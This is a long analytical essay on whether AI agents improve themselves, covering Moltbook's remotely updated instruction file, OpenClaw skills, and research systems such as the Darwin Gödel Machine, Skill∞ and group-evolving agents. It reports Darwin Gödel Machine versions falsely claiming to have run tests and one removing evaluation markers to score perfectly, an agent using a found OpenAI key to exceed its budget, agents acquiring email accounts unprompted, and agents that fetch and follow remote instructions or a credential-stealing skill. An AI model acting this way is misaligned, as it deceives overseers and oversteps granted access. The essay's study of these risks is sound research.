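Moltbook used the old checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, to get agents to come back. To join, the owner sent the agent a link to a skill file. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) explains that the file had commands for installing the skill, registering an account and posting. The file also had a few lines for the agent to add to HEARTBEAT.md: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, download a file of instructions from Moltbook and follow it.

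The agent's owner therefore approves once, and that approval covers instructions nobody has written yet. Whoever runs the site can change the file, and the agents will pick up the new version within hours. Willison hoped that the site's owner would never abuse this or let an intruder in. Meta has owned the site since March 2026. Retiring HEARTBEAT.md may not have ended this arrangement for agents that had already joined, because OpenClaw's upgrade tool copies the supported contents of that checklist into the new job.

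### One full cycle

Suppose the travel assistant from earlier has joined Moltbook. One airline issues boarding passes only through a phone app, which the assistant can't use.

1. The assistant reads a post. Its timer goes off, it visits Moltbook, and it finds another agent explaining how to control an Android phone over a network. Willison quotes a real post like this. Its author could wake the phone, open apps, tap and type, and it linked to a setup guide that he found really useful. Moltbook's checks are about who is posting, not whether the advice is right. Owners can verify an agent through their account on X, and since February 2026 a garbled maths puzzle has been meant to keep people out. A person can get past the puzzle by handing it to a model, so the helpful peer may be human. Other agents can vote a post up, but they don't have to try the method first.

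2. It judges the post. Here the only check is the base model's own opinion of whether the method is safe, true and relevant. Willison thought the newest models were better at recognising malicious instructions but a very long way from reliable. The default rules that OpenClaw supplies say to confirm destructive or irreversible actions that the user didn't ask for, which would not cover reading a guide and believing it. In this case the owner does get a say, because someone has to connect the phone. The best check would be a trial run, and the agent in the real post did one: it opened Google Maps before moving on to TikTok.

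3. It writes the change. Once it has obtained a boarding pass through the phone, the assistant saves the procedure as a learned skill. Alternatively, the owner could have typed "/learn" with the address of the setup guide. In July 2026 OpenClaw kept a skill made that way as a proposal until someone applied it, but by November it took effect immediately. The software checks the format and scans for security problems. By default no person looks at the skill first.

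4. It acts differently. The new skill can be in the catalogue by the next turn of the same conversation, so the assistant needn't even wait for a new session. On the next trip it opens the skill and gets the boarding pass without any trial and error. The airline now acts as an evaluator, since the pass either appears or doesn't, and the assistant can correct the skill if it fails. A skill for writing friendlier emails would get no such test. It might go on making the emails worse until the owner complained.

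5. It publishes the result. A learned skill belongs to a single agent, so the assistant has to write a post or upload the skill for others to benefit. The SOUL.md template includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, but it is up to the model to comply. The next agent to read the post then starts at step 1.

In *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls sites like Moltbook a giant shared scratchpad for AI agents, and asks how agents might use them to influence "blank slate" agents arriving for the first time. Something similar has happened on a small scale. FLUX, one of the agents that Bau Lab lists, got its initial setup from a conversation with another agent, Ash, instead of from a person.

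Chen, Guan and colleagues describe much the same cycle, in which agents pick up skills through use, share them in marketplaces and discuss them on forums. But they say they cannot measure whether the agents learn anything from the community. A typical Moltbook post may not have come from such a cycle either. Reporters traced many of the most widely shared posts to people who had told their agents what to write.

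### "150 runs later"

In mid-February 2026, a post titled "150 runs later: What a recursive self-improvement loop actually looks like" appeared on Moltbook. It received 24 upvotes and 26 comments in a week when most posts received no comments. Chen, Guan and colleagues quote its description of the loop. Every 15 minutes, a timer starts the agent, which reads a plan, picks the next unfinished item, does the work, marks it as done and logs the run. When the plan has no unfinished items left, the agent writes a new one.

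At that rate, 150 runs take about 37 and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed that the runs took place, but the loop is believable because any OpenClaw agent with a scheduled job and a text file could do this. Is it self-improvement in any of the three senses from earlier?

In the mildest sense, self-improvement means doing a task better after feedback. The quoted passage doesn't mention feedback. The agent marks an item as done, but this may only mean that it has stopped working on it. If the agent ran a test each time and tried again after a failure, the loop would qualify.

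Writing a new plan comes closer to the second sense, changing its own scaffold, because the plan is a file that the agent later follows. But a to-do list mostly changes what an agent works on, and may not make it any better at the work. If the travel assistant finishes a list of hotels to check and writes a list of trains, it does different work with the same ability. If one of the items were "fix the skill for rail refunds", completing it would be self-improvement in the second sense. The post's title suggests that at least some items were of this kind.

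Recursive self-improvement in the third, strict sense requires the agent to improve how it makes improvements. Writing a new plan could do this if the agent studied its logs, found that its plans kept failing for the same reason, and changed how it planned. The quoted description doesn't include such a step. The agent rewrites the plan, but the timer, the rule for picking the next item and the rule for when to plan again stay the same, so the description does not fully support the title.

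A reader of *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar point about a different loop. The reader called that loop iterative instead of recursive, because its ability to improve was not getting better, and expected roughly "linear" progress. That seems a fair guess about the Moltbook loop too, because it completes at most four items an hour however many it has already finished. Another reader replied that such a loop may not count as *self*-improvement, since the prompt is not part of the model. That objection holds only if "self" means the base model and not the whole agent.

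An OpenClaw agent could meet the strict definition by editing AGENTS.md, which contains its instructions for using its memory, or by writing a skill for writing skills. To find out whether such a change had worked, we would compare the improvements the agent made before and after it on similar tasks, rather than count completed runs.

### What stays fixed

The weights of an agent's base model stay the same however many times the agent repeats the cycle. The owner can switch to a different model and keep all the files. Clark found posts by agents about how it feels to change from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Any gain from such a switch comes from the company that trained the new model.

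The computing budget is also fixed unless the owner raises it. The owner pays for the model's use in every scheduled check and background review. The agent in "150 runs later" would run 96 times a day. If it shortened its interval to five minutes, it would run 288 times and cost about three times as much. Better notes might save some of this money by making each task shorter, but they don't provide more computing power by themselves. An agent can sometimes get around the budget, however. Willison mentions one that needed to transcribe a voice message, found a key for OpenAI's paid service and used it.

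The space for standing instructions is limited too. By default, OpenClaw includes at most 20,000 characters of each workspace file in the prompt, and at most 60,000 across all of these files. An agent that adds a lesson to AGENTS.md after every mistake will eventually run out of room and have to choose which lessons to drop. Skills partly avoid this limit because the agent opens them only when it needs them.

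Permissions are the least secure item on the list. OpenClaw stores its configuration and credentials outside the workspace, the folder where the agent starts, so an agent that only edits its notes won't touch them. But unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines the agent to a sealed-off area, its tools can reach other parts of the computer. Chen, Guan and colleagues include configuration among the things that personal agents modify for themselves. Sandboxed runs don't get the tool for writing learned skills, so in the current OpenClaw, an owner who wants the stronger barrier has to give up some of the learning.

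An agent can also expand what it can do without any new permission. Nobody gave Bau Lab's agents an email account, but their permission to install software was enough for them to get one.

### How posts could reach the weights

Peer output could change a base model if a company trained on it. Moltbook posts are easy to get. Chen, Guan and colleagues collected more than 200,000 of them through the site's public interface and put the dataset online.

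In the simplest version, posts would end up in the web text that companies use to train language models. They would be a tiny part of the total, and the model would learn to imitate bad advice along with good. Clark asks about a more deliberate version, in which someone filters Moltbook for posts that led to rich discussion or to "provable real world problem solving", and turns the site into a reinforcement-learning environment for future systems. In such an environment, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Clark also asks what happens when models trained this way join Moltbook.

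His two filters would probably produce quite different results. Discussion is a poor measure of quality, and according to one popular Moltbook post, the site rewarded "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". A company that trained on the liveliest threads might get a model that is good at generating discussion. Problem solving is a better target, but someone has to check that the problem was real and the solution worked, which is much harder than counting comments.

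The source of the content also matters. Chen, Guan and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate new behaviour on Moltbook from patterns that the models absorbed in training. When an agent writes about its own consciousness, it may be repeating what it learned from science fiction, and training on that text would add little. But when an agent reports that a certain command failed on a certain phone, it found that out by trying the command, so the next model could learn something from the report that was in no earlier training data.

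Meta moved the Moltbook team into its Superintelligence Labs after buying the site, so at least one developer of large models has easy access to the posts. That isn't evidence that Meta trains on them, and Clark only raised the possibility as a question. If a company did train on such posts, the scaffold loop would start to supply training data to the model-building loop. The effect would be slow, because a lesson from the travel assistant would have to pass the company's filter and go through a training run before the new model was released.

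## How much do agents gain by rewriting themselves?

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds usually get better at the tasks they practise on. The gains in published experiments range from about 1 to 30 percentage points. Few experiments directly measure whether each round of rewriting makes the next one more productive, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

These experiments use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, to select which edits to keep. When an OpenClaw agent saves a new skill, nobody reliably checks whether the skill is worth keeping.

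### The usual algorithm

Most of these systems follow the same steps. Suppose we want to improve the travel assistant, and we have 200 practice bookings on a simulated airline site.

1. Run the tasks. The assistant attempts the bookings, and the software records its actions and scores.
2. Diagnose the failures. A language model, often the assistant's own base model, reads the records and looks for causes. It might notice that the assistant gives up whenever a page loads slowly.
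3. Propose an edit. The model changes the instructions, a skill or the control code, perhaps by adding a script that waits and reloads the page.
4. Test the edit. The new version attempts some bookings, preferably ones that the model didn't see while it was writing the edit.
5. Keep or discard the edit, and start again from a surviving version.

How much an agent gains depends heavily on feedback from testing. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote its own skills for 83 varied tasks and then used them without testing them first. It passed 42.9% of the time, slightly less than the 45.5% it achieved without skills. With skills written by people, it passed 56.4% of the time, so good skills could help on these tasks.

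The quality of the feedback matters too. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how trustworthy they are, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. Across the papers they surveyed, researchers could demonstrate stronger self-improvement when the evaluator ranked higher.

### Level and rate

Suppose the travel assistant completes 40 of 100 bookings at first, then 45, 50 and 55 after three rounds of edits. Its level has risen, but each round added the same five bookings. If the scores were 45, 52 and 62 instead, its rate of improvement would have risen too. We would also need to know that the later rounds did not use more computing power, since that alone can increase the gain.

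Benchmark scores make it hard to judge whether agents are getting better at improving themselves, because the scores stop at 100%. An assistant that completes 97 of 100 bookings can gain at most three more, however much better it has become at this. A better test runs the old and new improvement procedures on the same starting agent with the same budget and compares how much each one adds. If the new procedure adds more, the rate of improvement has gone up once. To show that it keeps going up, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with successive procedures.

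*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "success-story algorithm" from the 1990s that undid a program's changes to itself unless they led to a lasting acceleration in reward. Most newer systems keep an edit if the score goes up, which is a much easier test to pass.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody knows how to prove this for ordinary software, so in 2025 Jenny Zhang and her colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark. They called the result the Darwin Gödel Machine because it produces many versions of an agent, and the better versions get more descendants.

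It begins with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. The base model never changes. Each iteration then goes like this:

- The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that score well and have few offspring so far, but any version has some chance.
- A separate model reads the parent's records and suggests something to improve.
- The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
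- The new version attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent, even when it scores below its parent.

The last rule exists because a useful change may not help immediately. An agent might add a tool that hurts its performance until a later version learns to use it properly. Some ancestors of the best agent in the main experiment had done worse than their parents, so a system that built only on the current best agent could not have followed the same path.

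The researchers reported that the agents' score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the agents' edits were ones a human engineer might have tried. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, write several solutions and choose between them, and keep a record of failed attempts.

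The system gained an average of less than 0.4 points per iteration on SWE-bench, but an average doesn't show whether the gains grew over time. A more informative control experiment had the original agent make all the modifications, so the agents it produced could improve but the modifier could not. This version gained less and its progress tapered off sooner, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements than the original was. This is real recursion, but it helped to keep progress going without visibly speeding it up.

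By the researchers' estimate, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

### Improving the improver

Several systems from 2026 work on the improvement procedure more directly than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Three are Skill∞, MetaSkill-Evolve (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and Hyperagents, which also comes from Zhang's group. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers and a co-author at Penn State, presents a fourth.

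| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | The agent's program, including the part that modifies it | Base model, evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents | Coding, reviewing papers, robot training, grading maths |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | A task skill, and five files of advice on how to improve it | Base model, and the five steps that use the files | Office documents, web research, simulated household chores |
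| Skill∞ | A skill for each task, and one "meta-skill" for improving skills | Base model and scoring | 83 varied computer tasks, and speeding up graphics-chip code |
| Self-Improvement Memory | The scaffold's code, and a record of past edits | Base model, and the search procedure | Coding, text classification, office work, engineering design |

Skill∞ gives the clearest measurement of the rate of improvement. Its meta-skill is a set of instructions for diagnosing a skill's failures, writing a new version and deciding whether to keep it. Tao and colleagues score a meta-skill by how much it improves other skills within a fixed budget, and let the agent use the meta-skill to revise the meta-skill itself.

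The agent noticed that, while working on a skill for exporting the parts of a 3D scene, it had accepted two new versions in a row even though the test kept failing with the same error. It added a rule to the meta-skill: when a new version only ties with the old one, check whether it has made progress on the error it was supposed to fix. The meta-skill's average gain rose from 0.55 to 0.83, where 1 would mean going from complete failure to complete success.

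The next revision tied. The agent tried two more and kept neither, which used up its limit of four. So the rate of improvement rose once and then stayed the same. We can't conclude that it would never have risen again, because four attempts is very few and a score of 0.83 leaves little room to improve.

The revised meta-skill also helped on the full set of 83 tasks. The agent's pass rate was 55.9% with skills it produced using the original meta-skill and 60.7% with skills it produced using the revised one. Without skills, its pass rate was 45.5%. If that is a fair baseline, the gain grew from about 10 points to 15. However, nine tasks in media production account for roughly half of the net difference, and scores in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial tasks fell slightly.

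Revising the meta-skill used about 98 million input tokens (the word fragments that models read), as many as producing eleven ordinary skills. That is fairly worthwhile for someone who needs 83 skills, but not for someone who needs three. The travel assistant would probably never benefit enough to justify it.

The evidence from MetaSkill-Evolve is weaker. On questions about office documents, the base model scored 31.8% alone, 48.9% when the system improved only its task skill, and 55.3% when the system could also revise its five files of advice. Wang and colleagues attribute the last 6.4 points to the system improving how it improves. The same step added 8.1 points on web research and 1.9 on household chores, where the model already succeeded 92% of the time.

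This reading has two problems. Some of the extra points may come from trying more things, because the full system could try up to three edits per iteration and borrow ideas from other branches of the search, while the simpler system could try only one edit. The results also seem to vary a lot from run to run. When the researchers ran the full system for six iterations instead of five, it scored 48.9% on the office questions, the same as the simpler system. They published no figures for token use or monetary cost.

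### Remembering what failed

An agent may run many rounds of improvement, and get better results from one campaign to the next, without any person or machine learning more about how to improve. Chen and colleagues mention the term "scientific amnesia" for this.

Yu and colleagues address this with a notebook. Each entry describes a suspected problem with the scaffold, then lists the edits the system has tried, the tasks it predicted each edit would fix, and the tasks each edit did fix. The models that propose and select edits read the whole notebook every round.

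A small example shows why the notebook could help. During one run, the system added a check that stopped the agent from declaring a task finished too early, and the researchers then moved the scaffold to a harder benchmark. With the notebook, the system had a record of the check's purpose, so it kept the check and extended it to cover whether a solution was the best possible or merely worked. Without the notebook, the system made the check stricter, had to repair it twice after it jammed, and wrongly recorded that it had introduced the check in its first round on the new benchmark.

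The main test of the notebook is better than most in this field because the researchers repeated it. They evolved ten scaffolds independently on a coding benchmark, then evolved each one further on a harder benchmark for ten rounds, once with the notebook and once without. The average score rose from 18.4% to 19.3% without the notebook and to 21.7% with it. The run with the notebook scored higher in nine of the ten pairs.

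The notebook added about four successes in 165 attempts at 33 tasks. This is a small gain in absolute terms, though it raised the improvement over the same number of rounds from about 1 point to 3.3 points. A round took around four hours, so a ten-round run took nearly two days. Runs with and without the notebook had the same number of rounds and proposals, but not necessarily the same amount of computing, and reading the notebook takes some.

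The procedure that uses the notebook never changed, so this system has a better memory but does not rewrite how it improves. Hyperagents went further, since some of them developed persistent memory and ways of tracking their own performance that nobody had built in. Zhang's group then took improvers that had evolved on reviewing papers and training robots, and gave them the new task of producing agents that grade maths solutions. Within 50 attempts they produced better graders than the original improver did. So they had learned something general about making agents better, which is probably the most encouraging result here for people who expect recursion to matter. As with the other systems, the result compares a later improver with an early one, and does not show that the advantage grows with every generation.

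### What happens in later rounds

We would expect any speed-up in self-improvement to show in long runs. The best round-by-round figures come from *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba. Its agents answer questions about the files of a fictional law firm, and an answer passes only if it meets every item on a marking scheme. The system first studies the files, then spends five rounds revising its instructions, skills and memory. It starts each run by dividing the practice questions among several learners and merging what they find.

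| Round | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, practice questions | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, new questions | Qwen3.8-Flash, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After studying the files | 34.7% | 33% | 34% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 48% | 46% |
| 2 | 48.7% | 55% | 43% |
| 3 | 47.3% | 43% | 46% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 52% | 39% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 48% | 40% |

Both models improve sharply in the first round. After that, DeepSeek's scores on new questions go up and down without a trend, and Qwen's drift downwards. With only 100 new questions, a difference of about five points between rounds could easily be luck.

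Zhu and colleagues report that DeepSeek's score rose from 30%, before the system had studied anything, to 55%. The 55% comes from round 2, which scored best on the new questions but nearly worst on the practice ones. Someone choosing a version without seeing the test results would sensibly have picked round 5, which scored 48%, still a big improvement over 30%.

The strict marking makes the first round's gain look bigger. Between the initial study of the files and round 2, the share of items that DeepSeek got right rose by only about five points, from 78.9% to 84.1%. Each question has around ten items, so getting slightly more of them right can turn many nearly correct answers into passes.

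One example suggests why progress would stop so soon. The agents had to find the firm's latest signed merger with a "no-shop" clause, which forbids the seller from looking for other buyers. At first the Qwen agent accepted a contract only if the clause was headed "No-Shop". After learning, it also looked for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", and it found a more recent deal. This knowledge is valuable, but an agent can gain it only once. If scaffold edits mostly fill in missing information of this kind, the early rounds will fill the biggest gaps and later rounds will add less.

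Results from the other systems are also consistent with diminishing returns. Tao and colleagues varied how many new versions of a skill the agent could try, using tasks on which they already knew the method worked well. The pass rate was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% with one attempt and 82.5% with eight. The first attempt added 35 points, and the next seven together added another 35, an average of 5 each.

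Longer runs of MetaSkill-Evolve did worse than short ones. On the office questions, the score fell from 48.9% after six iterations to 41.4% after twelve and 39.8% after 24. Wang and colleagues blame the schedule, because the longer runs revised the five files of advice no more times than the short ones, so more iterations passed between revisions. They may be right, but the longer search may also have found more edits that suited the validation tasks by accident. Either way, an agent that was getting steadily better at improving itself should not have scored lower after four times as many rounds.

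### Do the gains carry over?

Most researchers now guard against overfitting by testing on tasks that the system never saw. This is necessary but doesn't catch all overfitting, because the unseen tasks usually come from the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues evolved a text-classification scaffold that did better than their starting scaffold on unseen examples from the original datasets. On eight other datasets, it scored 72.9%, below the starting scaffold's 75.7%.

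Changing the base model caused the same problem. The researchers evolved scaffolds for Claude Opus 5.5 in four subject areas and then ran them with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all four, Gemini scored 0.6 to 5.5 points lower with the evolved scaffold than with the original. An instruction that compensates for one model's recurring error may only distract a model that doesn't make it.

These losses were recoverable. After ten more rounds with Gemini, using the notebook, all four scaffolds outperformed ones that had evolved for Gemini from scratch. A scaffold can also be designed for several models from the start. One text-classification scaffold that evolved on feedback from three models averaged 75.2%, the same as three separate scaffolds, compared with 73.3% for the original.

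Some other gains have transferred without extra work. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine kept much of their advantage when the researchers gave them different base models, and those that had evolved on one programming language were also better at others. Better ways to read and edit files are useful to nearly any coding agent, unlike knowledge of how one law firm labels its mergers.

The original meta-skill in Skill∞ has the agent read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions before it revises a skill. This is a reasonable way to write a good skill, and it is how the agent found out what was wrong with its 3D export, but a deployed agent rarely has tests or solutions to read. The travel assistant can find out that a booking failed, but not which of its actions a grader would have marked down.

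An agent can also satisfy the evaluator without doing the task. Some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine falsely reported running software tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts with a check that relied on special markers in the agent's records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. For this reason, Tao's group keeps scoring inaccessible to the agent. This blocks direct tampering but can't correct a test that rewards the wrong behavior.

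### Better scaffolds and better models

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain was impressive in 2025. Such gains can be compared with those from switching to a newer base model. Yu and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, with four generations of Google's Gemini models. For each model, they tested the original scaffold, one that evolved from scratch, and one that evolved with the notebook. After the first generation, the notebook version started from the previous model's scaffold.

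| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved from scratch | Evolved with the notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% |

Going from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash added 52 points with no change to the scaffold. The largest gain from scaffold evolution in the table is 6.6 points, so 2.5 Flash with an evolved scaffold still scores far below 3.5 Flash with the original one.

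At the bottom of the table, by contrast, evolving the scaffold added more than changing the model. Switching from 3.8 Flash to Argon with the original scaffold added 2.5 points, while evolving a scaffold for Argon added 5.9. Evolution from scratch eliminated about 4% of 2.5 Flash's failures, 10% of 3.5 Flash's, 13% of 3.8 Flash's and 57% of Argon's. This could mean that stronger models gain more from self-improvement, but the test set has only 45 tasks, so the 57% figure depends on two or three of them, and the researchers ran each procedure once.

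Another result supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3.8 Flash normally proposed and selected the edits, but when Claude Opus 5.5 did both in the first stage of the coding experiments, the gains were larger from both starting scaffolds. If that holds up, a company that trains a better model also gets a better scaffold improver, without anyone improving the improvement procedure. The model-building loop would then speed up the scaffold loop from time to time.

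### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy applied the same algorithm to the code that trains a model. His project, autoresearch, gives a coding agent one file, which defines a small language model and how to train it. The agent changes the file, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. If the result is better, the agent keeps the change. If not, it goes back to the previous version and tries another change. It can run about 100 of these experiments overnight. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent can't edit the code that prepares the data and scores the model.

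Karpathy left an agent running for about two days on the training code of nanochat, his small open-source chatbot. It tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped. He found that these changes also worked on a larger model, where together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He had already tuned the code by hand.

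Here an agent does make a language model cheaper to train, but the loop is not recursive. The agent runs on a large commercial model, and the small model it trains is only scored, so after 700 experiments the agent is no better at research than it was before the first. To make the loop recursive, someone would have to train the next version of the large model with the improved code and then let it run the experiments. At that size, a trial takes far longer than five minutes.

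## Do agents become more capable by learning from one another?

The agents in these experiments mostly improved alone. A deployed agent can also read what thousands of others have tried, which could spare it a lot of trial and error. So far, researchers have found clearer evidence that this saves effort than that it makes agents more capable. In the most careful test, agents that could copy one another's skills did not clearly outperform agents that learned alone at the same cost. Larger gains come from systems with a single program that pools the agents' records and a benchmark that scores every new version, both of which Moltbook lacks.

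### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook is an obvious place to look for agents learning from one another. Chen, Guan and colleagues downloaded its posts twice in February 2026, the second time about three weeks after the site opened. Between the two downloads, Moltbook deleted 57,093 posts, mostly spam about minting cryptocurrency tokens. The researchers removed more spam and analysed the remaining 231,080 posts, along with 1.55 million comments.

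Some of the posts would have been useful to other agents. One described a skill that turns a doctor's daily medical newsletter into a podcast for the commute. Another warned of a marketplace skill that posed as a weather tool and stole credentials. But there was little real discussion:

- The agents made about nine statements for every question.
- 93% of comments responded to the original post. Only 7% replied to another comment, compared with 30–50% on Reddit.
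- The mean number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first eleven days to 8.3 during a three-day flood of spam, and then to 1.7 in the following week. By then, more than half of the posts had no comments at all.

These measurements have some problems. The researchers counted a post as a question if its title contained a question mark, which caught 87% of the questions in a sample they read. Moltbook's interface supplied only the first 100 comments on each post, and early comments are more likely to respond to the post itself. Still, the pattern was much the same in the last week, when few posts had that many comments.

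More seriously, all of these figures measure how much agents talk, not how capable they are. Most programmers who copy an answer from an online forum never reply to it. An agent could likewise read a post, save a skill and leave no public trace. So agents could be learning a lot at 1.7 comments per post, or nothing at 31.7. To find out, researchers would need copies of an agent's files from before and after it read a post, and would have to test both versions on the same tasks.

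One pattern in the data suggests that agents were missing opportunities. Questions attracted more comments than statements in every period (41.1 compared with 30.7 in the first), so an agent with a specific problem would have done well to ask about it. Yet the share of questions fell slightly over time, from 10.2% to 9.3%.

### How much of it was the agents' own work?

Moltbook reported more than 2.8 million registered agents by the time Chen, Guan and colleagues wrote, but that number means little. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Anyone could have added more with a simple script. 404 Media reported that a security flaw also let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the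 most shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to separate the agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each agent, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. A score below 0.5 suggests a timer and a score above 1 suggests a person. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5 and 36.8% scored above 1. The other agents on the site, nearly two thirds of the total, had posted too little to classify.

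Li used these scores to look for the origins of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, hostility to humans and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Three began with irregular agents and one with an agent in the middle range. The first agents to post about the other two had too few posts to score. Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly the work of people, since none of them began with a clearly regular agent. That may well be right, but the evidence is weak, because only four of the first posters had scores, and four agents picked at random would include no regular ones about 29% of the time.

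Li's second test uses the forced restart. A security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours at the beginning of February, though the exact start and end times in the paper are further apart than that. Afterwards, every agent's owner had to arrange new credentials for it. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that people drove the first wave of activity.

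The inference is reasonable, because owners who were paying close attention would have got their agents back online first. But part of the difference may come from the method. Li's calculation uses all of an agent's posts in order, so the outage itself would count as one of the gaps. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap among its eleven intervals, would score about 1.6, and Li would class it as irregular even if nobody had ever prompted it.

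Li also found that hostile posts about humans fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.14% after the restart, as we would expect if people had been producing them and lost interest. The phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, but it came from Moltbook's own skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Some of what looked like a shared culture was therefore agents responding to the same instructions.

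The best evidence of manipulation is that four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so one person was almost certainly running all four.

This flood also makes the figures from Chen, Guan and colleagues harder to interpret. Their first period includes 5 February, and the daily mean peaked at about 137 comments per post around that date. Part of the later drop may therefore have occurred because the flood ended, not because agents lost interest. But the median also fell, from four comments to none, and a one-day flood would have affected the median much less than the mean.

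### What could peers add?

Suppose a rail company changes its refund form, and each attempt to find a procedure that works has a one-in-twenty chance of success. An agent working alone will need 20 attempts on average, so a hundred agents searching separately will need about 2,000. If they take turns and share the first success, they will need about 20 in total, plus the effort the other 99 agents spend finding and copying the shared procedure.

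This is an enormous saving, but every agent ends up with a skill it would eventually have found alone. To become more capable than solitary agents with the same budget, the group has to use what it saved to look for something new. It might also combine discoveries. One agent works out how to download the form, another how to fill it in, and a third puts the two together.

The saving also depends on how much the agents' attempts differ. If twenty agents each make one independent attempt at the refund form, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If they run the same base model with similar instructions, they may all try the same thing, and in the worst case twenty attempts are no better than one. Real agents will fall somewhere in between, because even agents running the same model have different files and experiences.

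An agent then has to recognise the better idea. If 5 of every 100 posts contain useful advice, and an agent judges any post correctly 80% of the time, it will accept 4 of the useful posts and 19 of the useless ones. Even with fairly reliable judgement, only about 17% of the advice it accepts is useful. Trying the advice out would help, but trials cost money, and some skills have no clear test.

### When one program does the sharing

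Sharing works best when the agents do not have to decide whether to share or whom to believe. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, started from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one line of descent learns nothing from another. They changed it so that two agents at a time pool their experience. In each iteration:

1. The system picks two parents from its archive. It multiplies each agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how different its successes are from those of the most similar agents. This favours good agents that solve unusual tasks.
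2. It collects each parent's past code changes, its attempt at a task it has failed, the record of that attempt and the result.
3. Both parents receive all of this material. Each one uses it to write changes to its own code, so two parents produce two new agents.
4. The system tests the new agents and archives them as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

The comparison system followed the original design, with one parent and no sharing between branches. It ran for twice as many iterations, so both systems produced the same number of agents. Most of the expense is testing, and the researchers estimate that each system cost about $13,000 to run on SWE-bench. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench problems with sharing and 56.7% without it. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

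The agents' histories suggest how sharing helped. The researchers identified nine important tools that agents invented during the SWE-bench runs. The best agent with sharing had eight of them, and five of those eight came from different parents. The best agent without sharing had only five. Other branches had discovered the four it lacked, but it could not get them.

Weng and colleagues also inserted bugs into agents' code. An agent paired with a healthy partner needed an average of 1.4 iterations to repair itself, while an agent on its own needed 5. This is a rather easy test for sharing, because the faulty agent can look at a partner that works.

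These gains are large, but sharing may not explain all of them. The two systems also chose parent agents differently, and a preference for unusual agents might help even if the agents never exchanged anything. Luck probably played some part too, since one good invention can shape everything that follows, and the researchers do not report repeated runs of the main comparison.

*The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a system that draws on the records of a whole population instead of a group of two. Its best agents scored 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot, 3.2 and 5.9 points above the best agents from Weng's method under matched settings. The researchers partly addressed the question of luck by repeating the runs, twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. The weakest run with the wider pool still had a higher top score during the search than the strongest run with groups of two.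 So a wider pool seems to help, at least in coding, where running the software tests each new version fairly reliably.

In this system, a central program chooses the parents, every agent shares its complete records, including its failures, and all the agents serve the same goal. Nothing on Moltbook works this way. An OpenClaw agent there sees only what another agent or its owner decided to publish.

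### When agents have to learn for themselves

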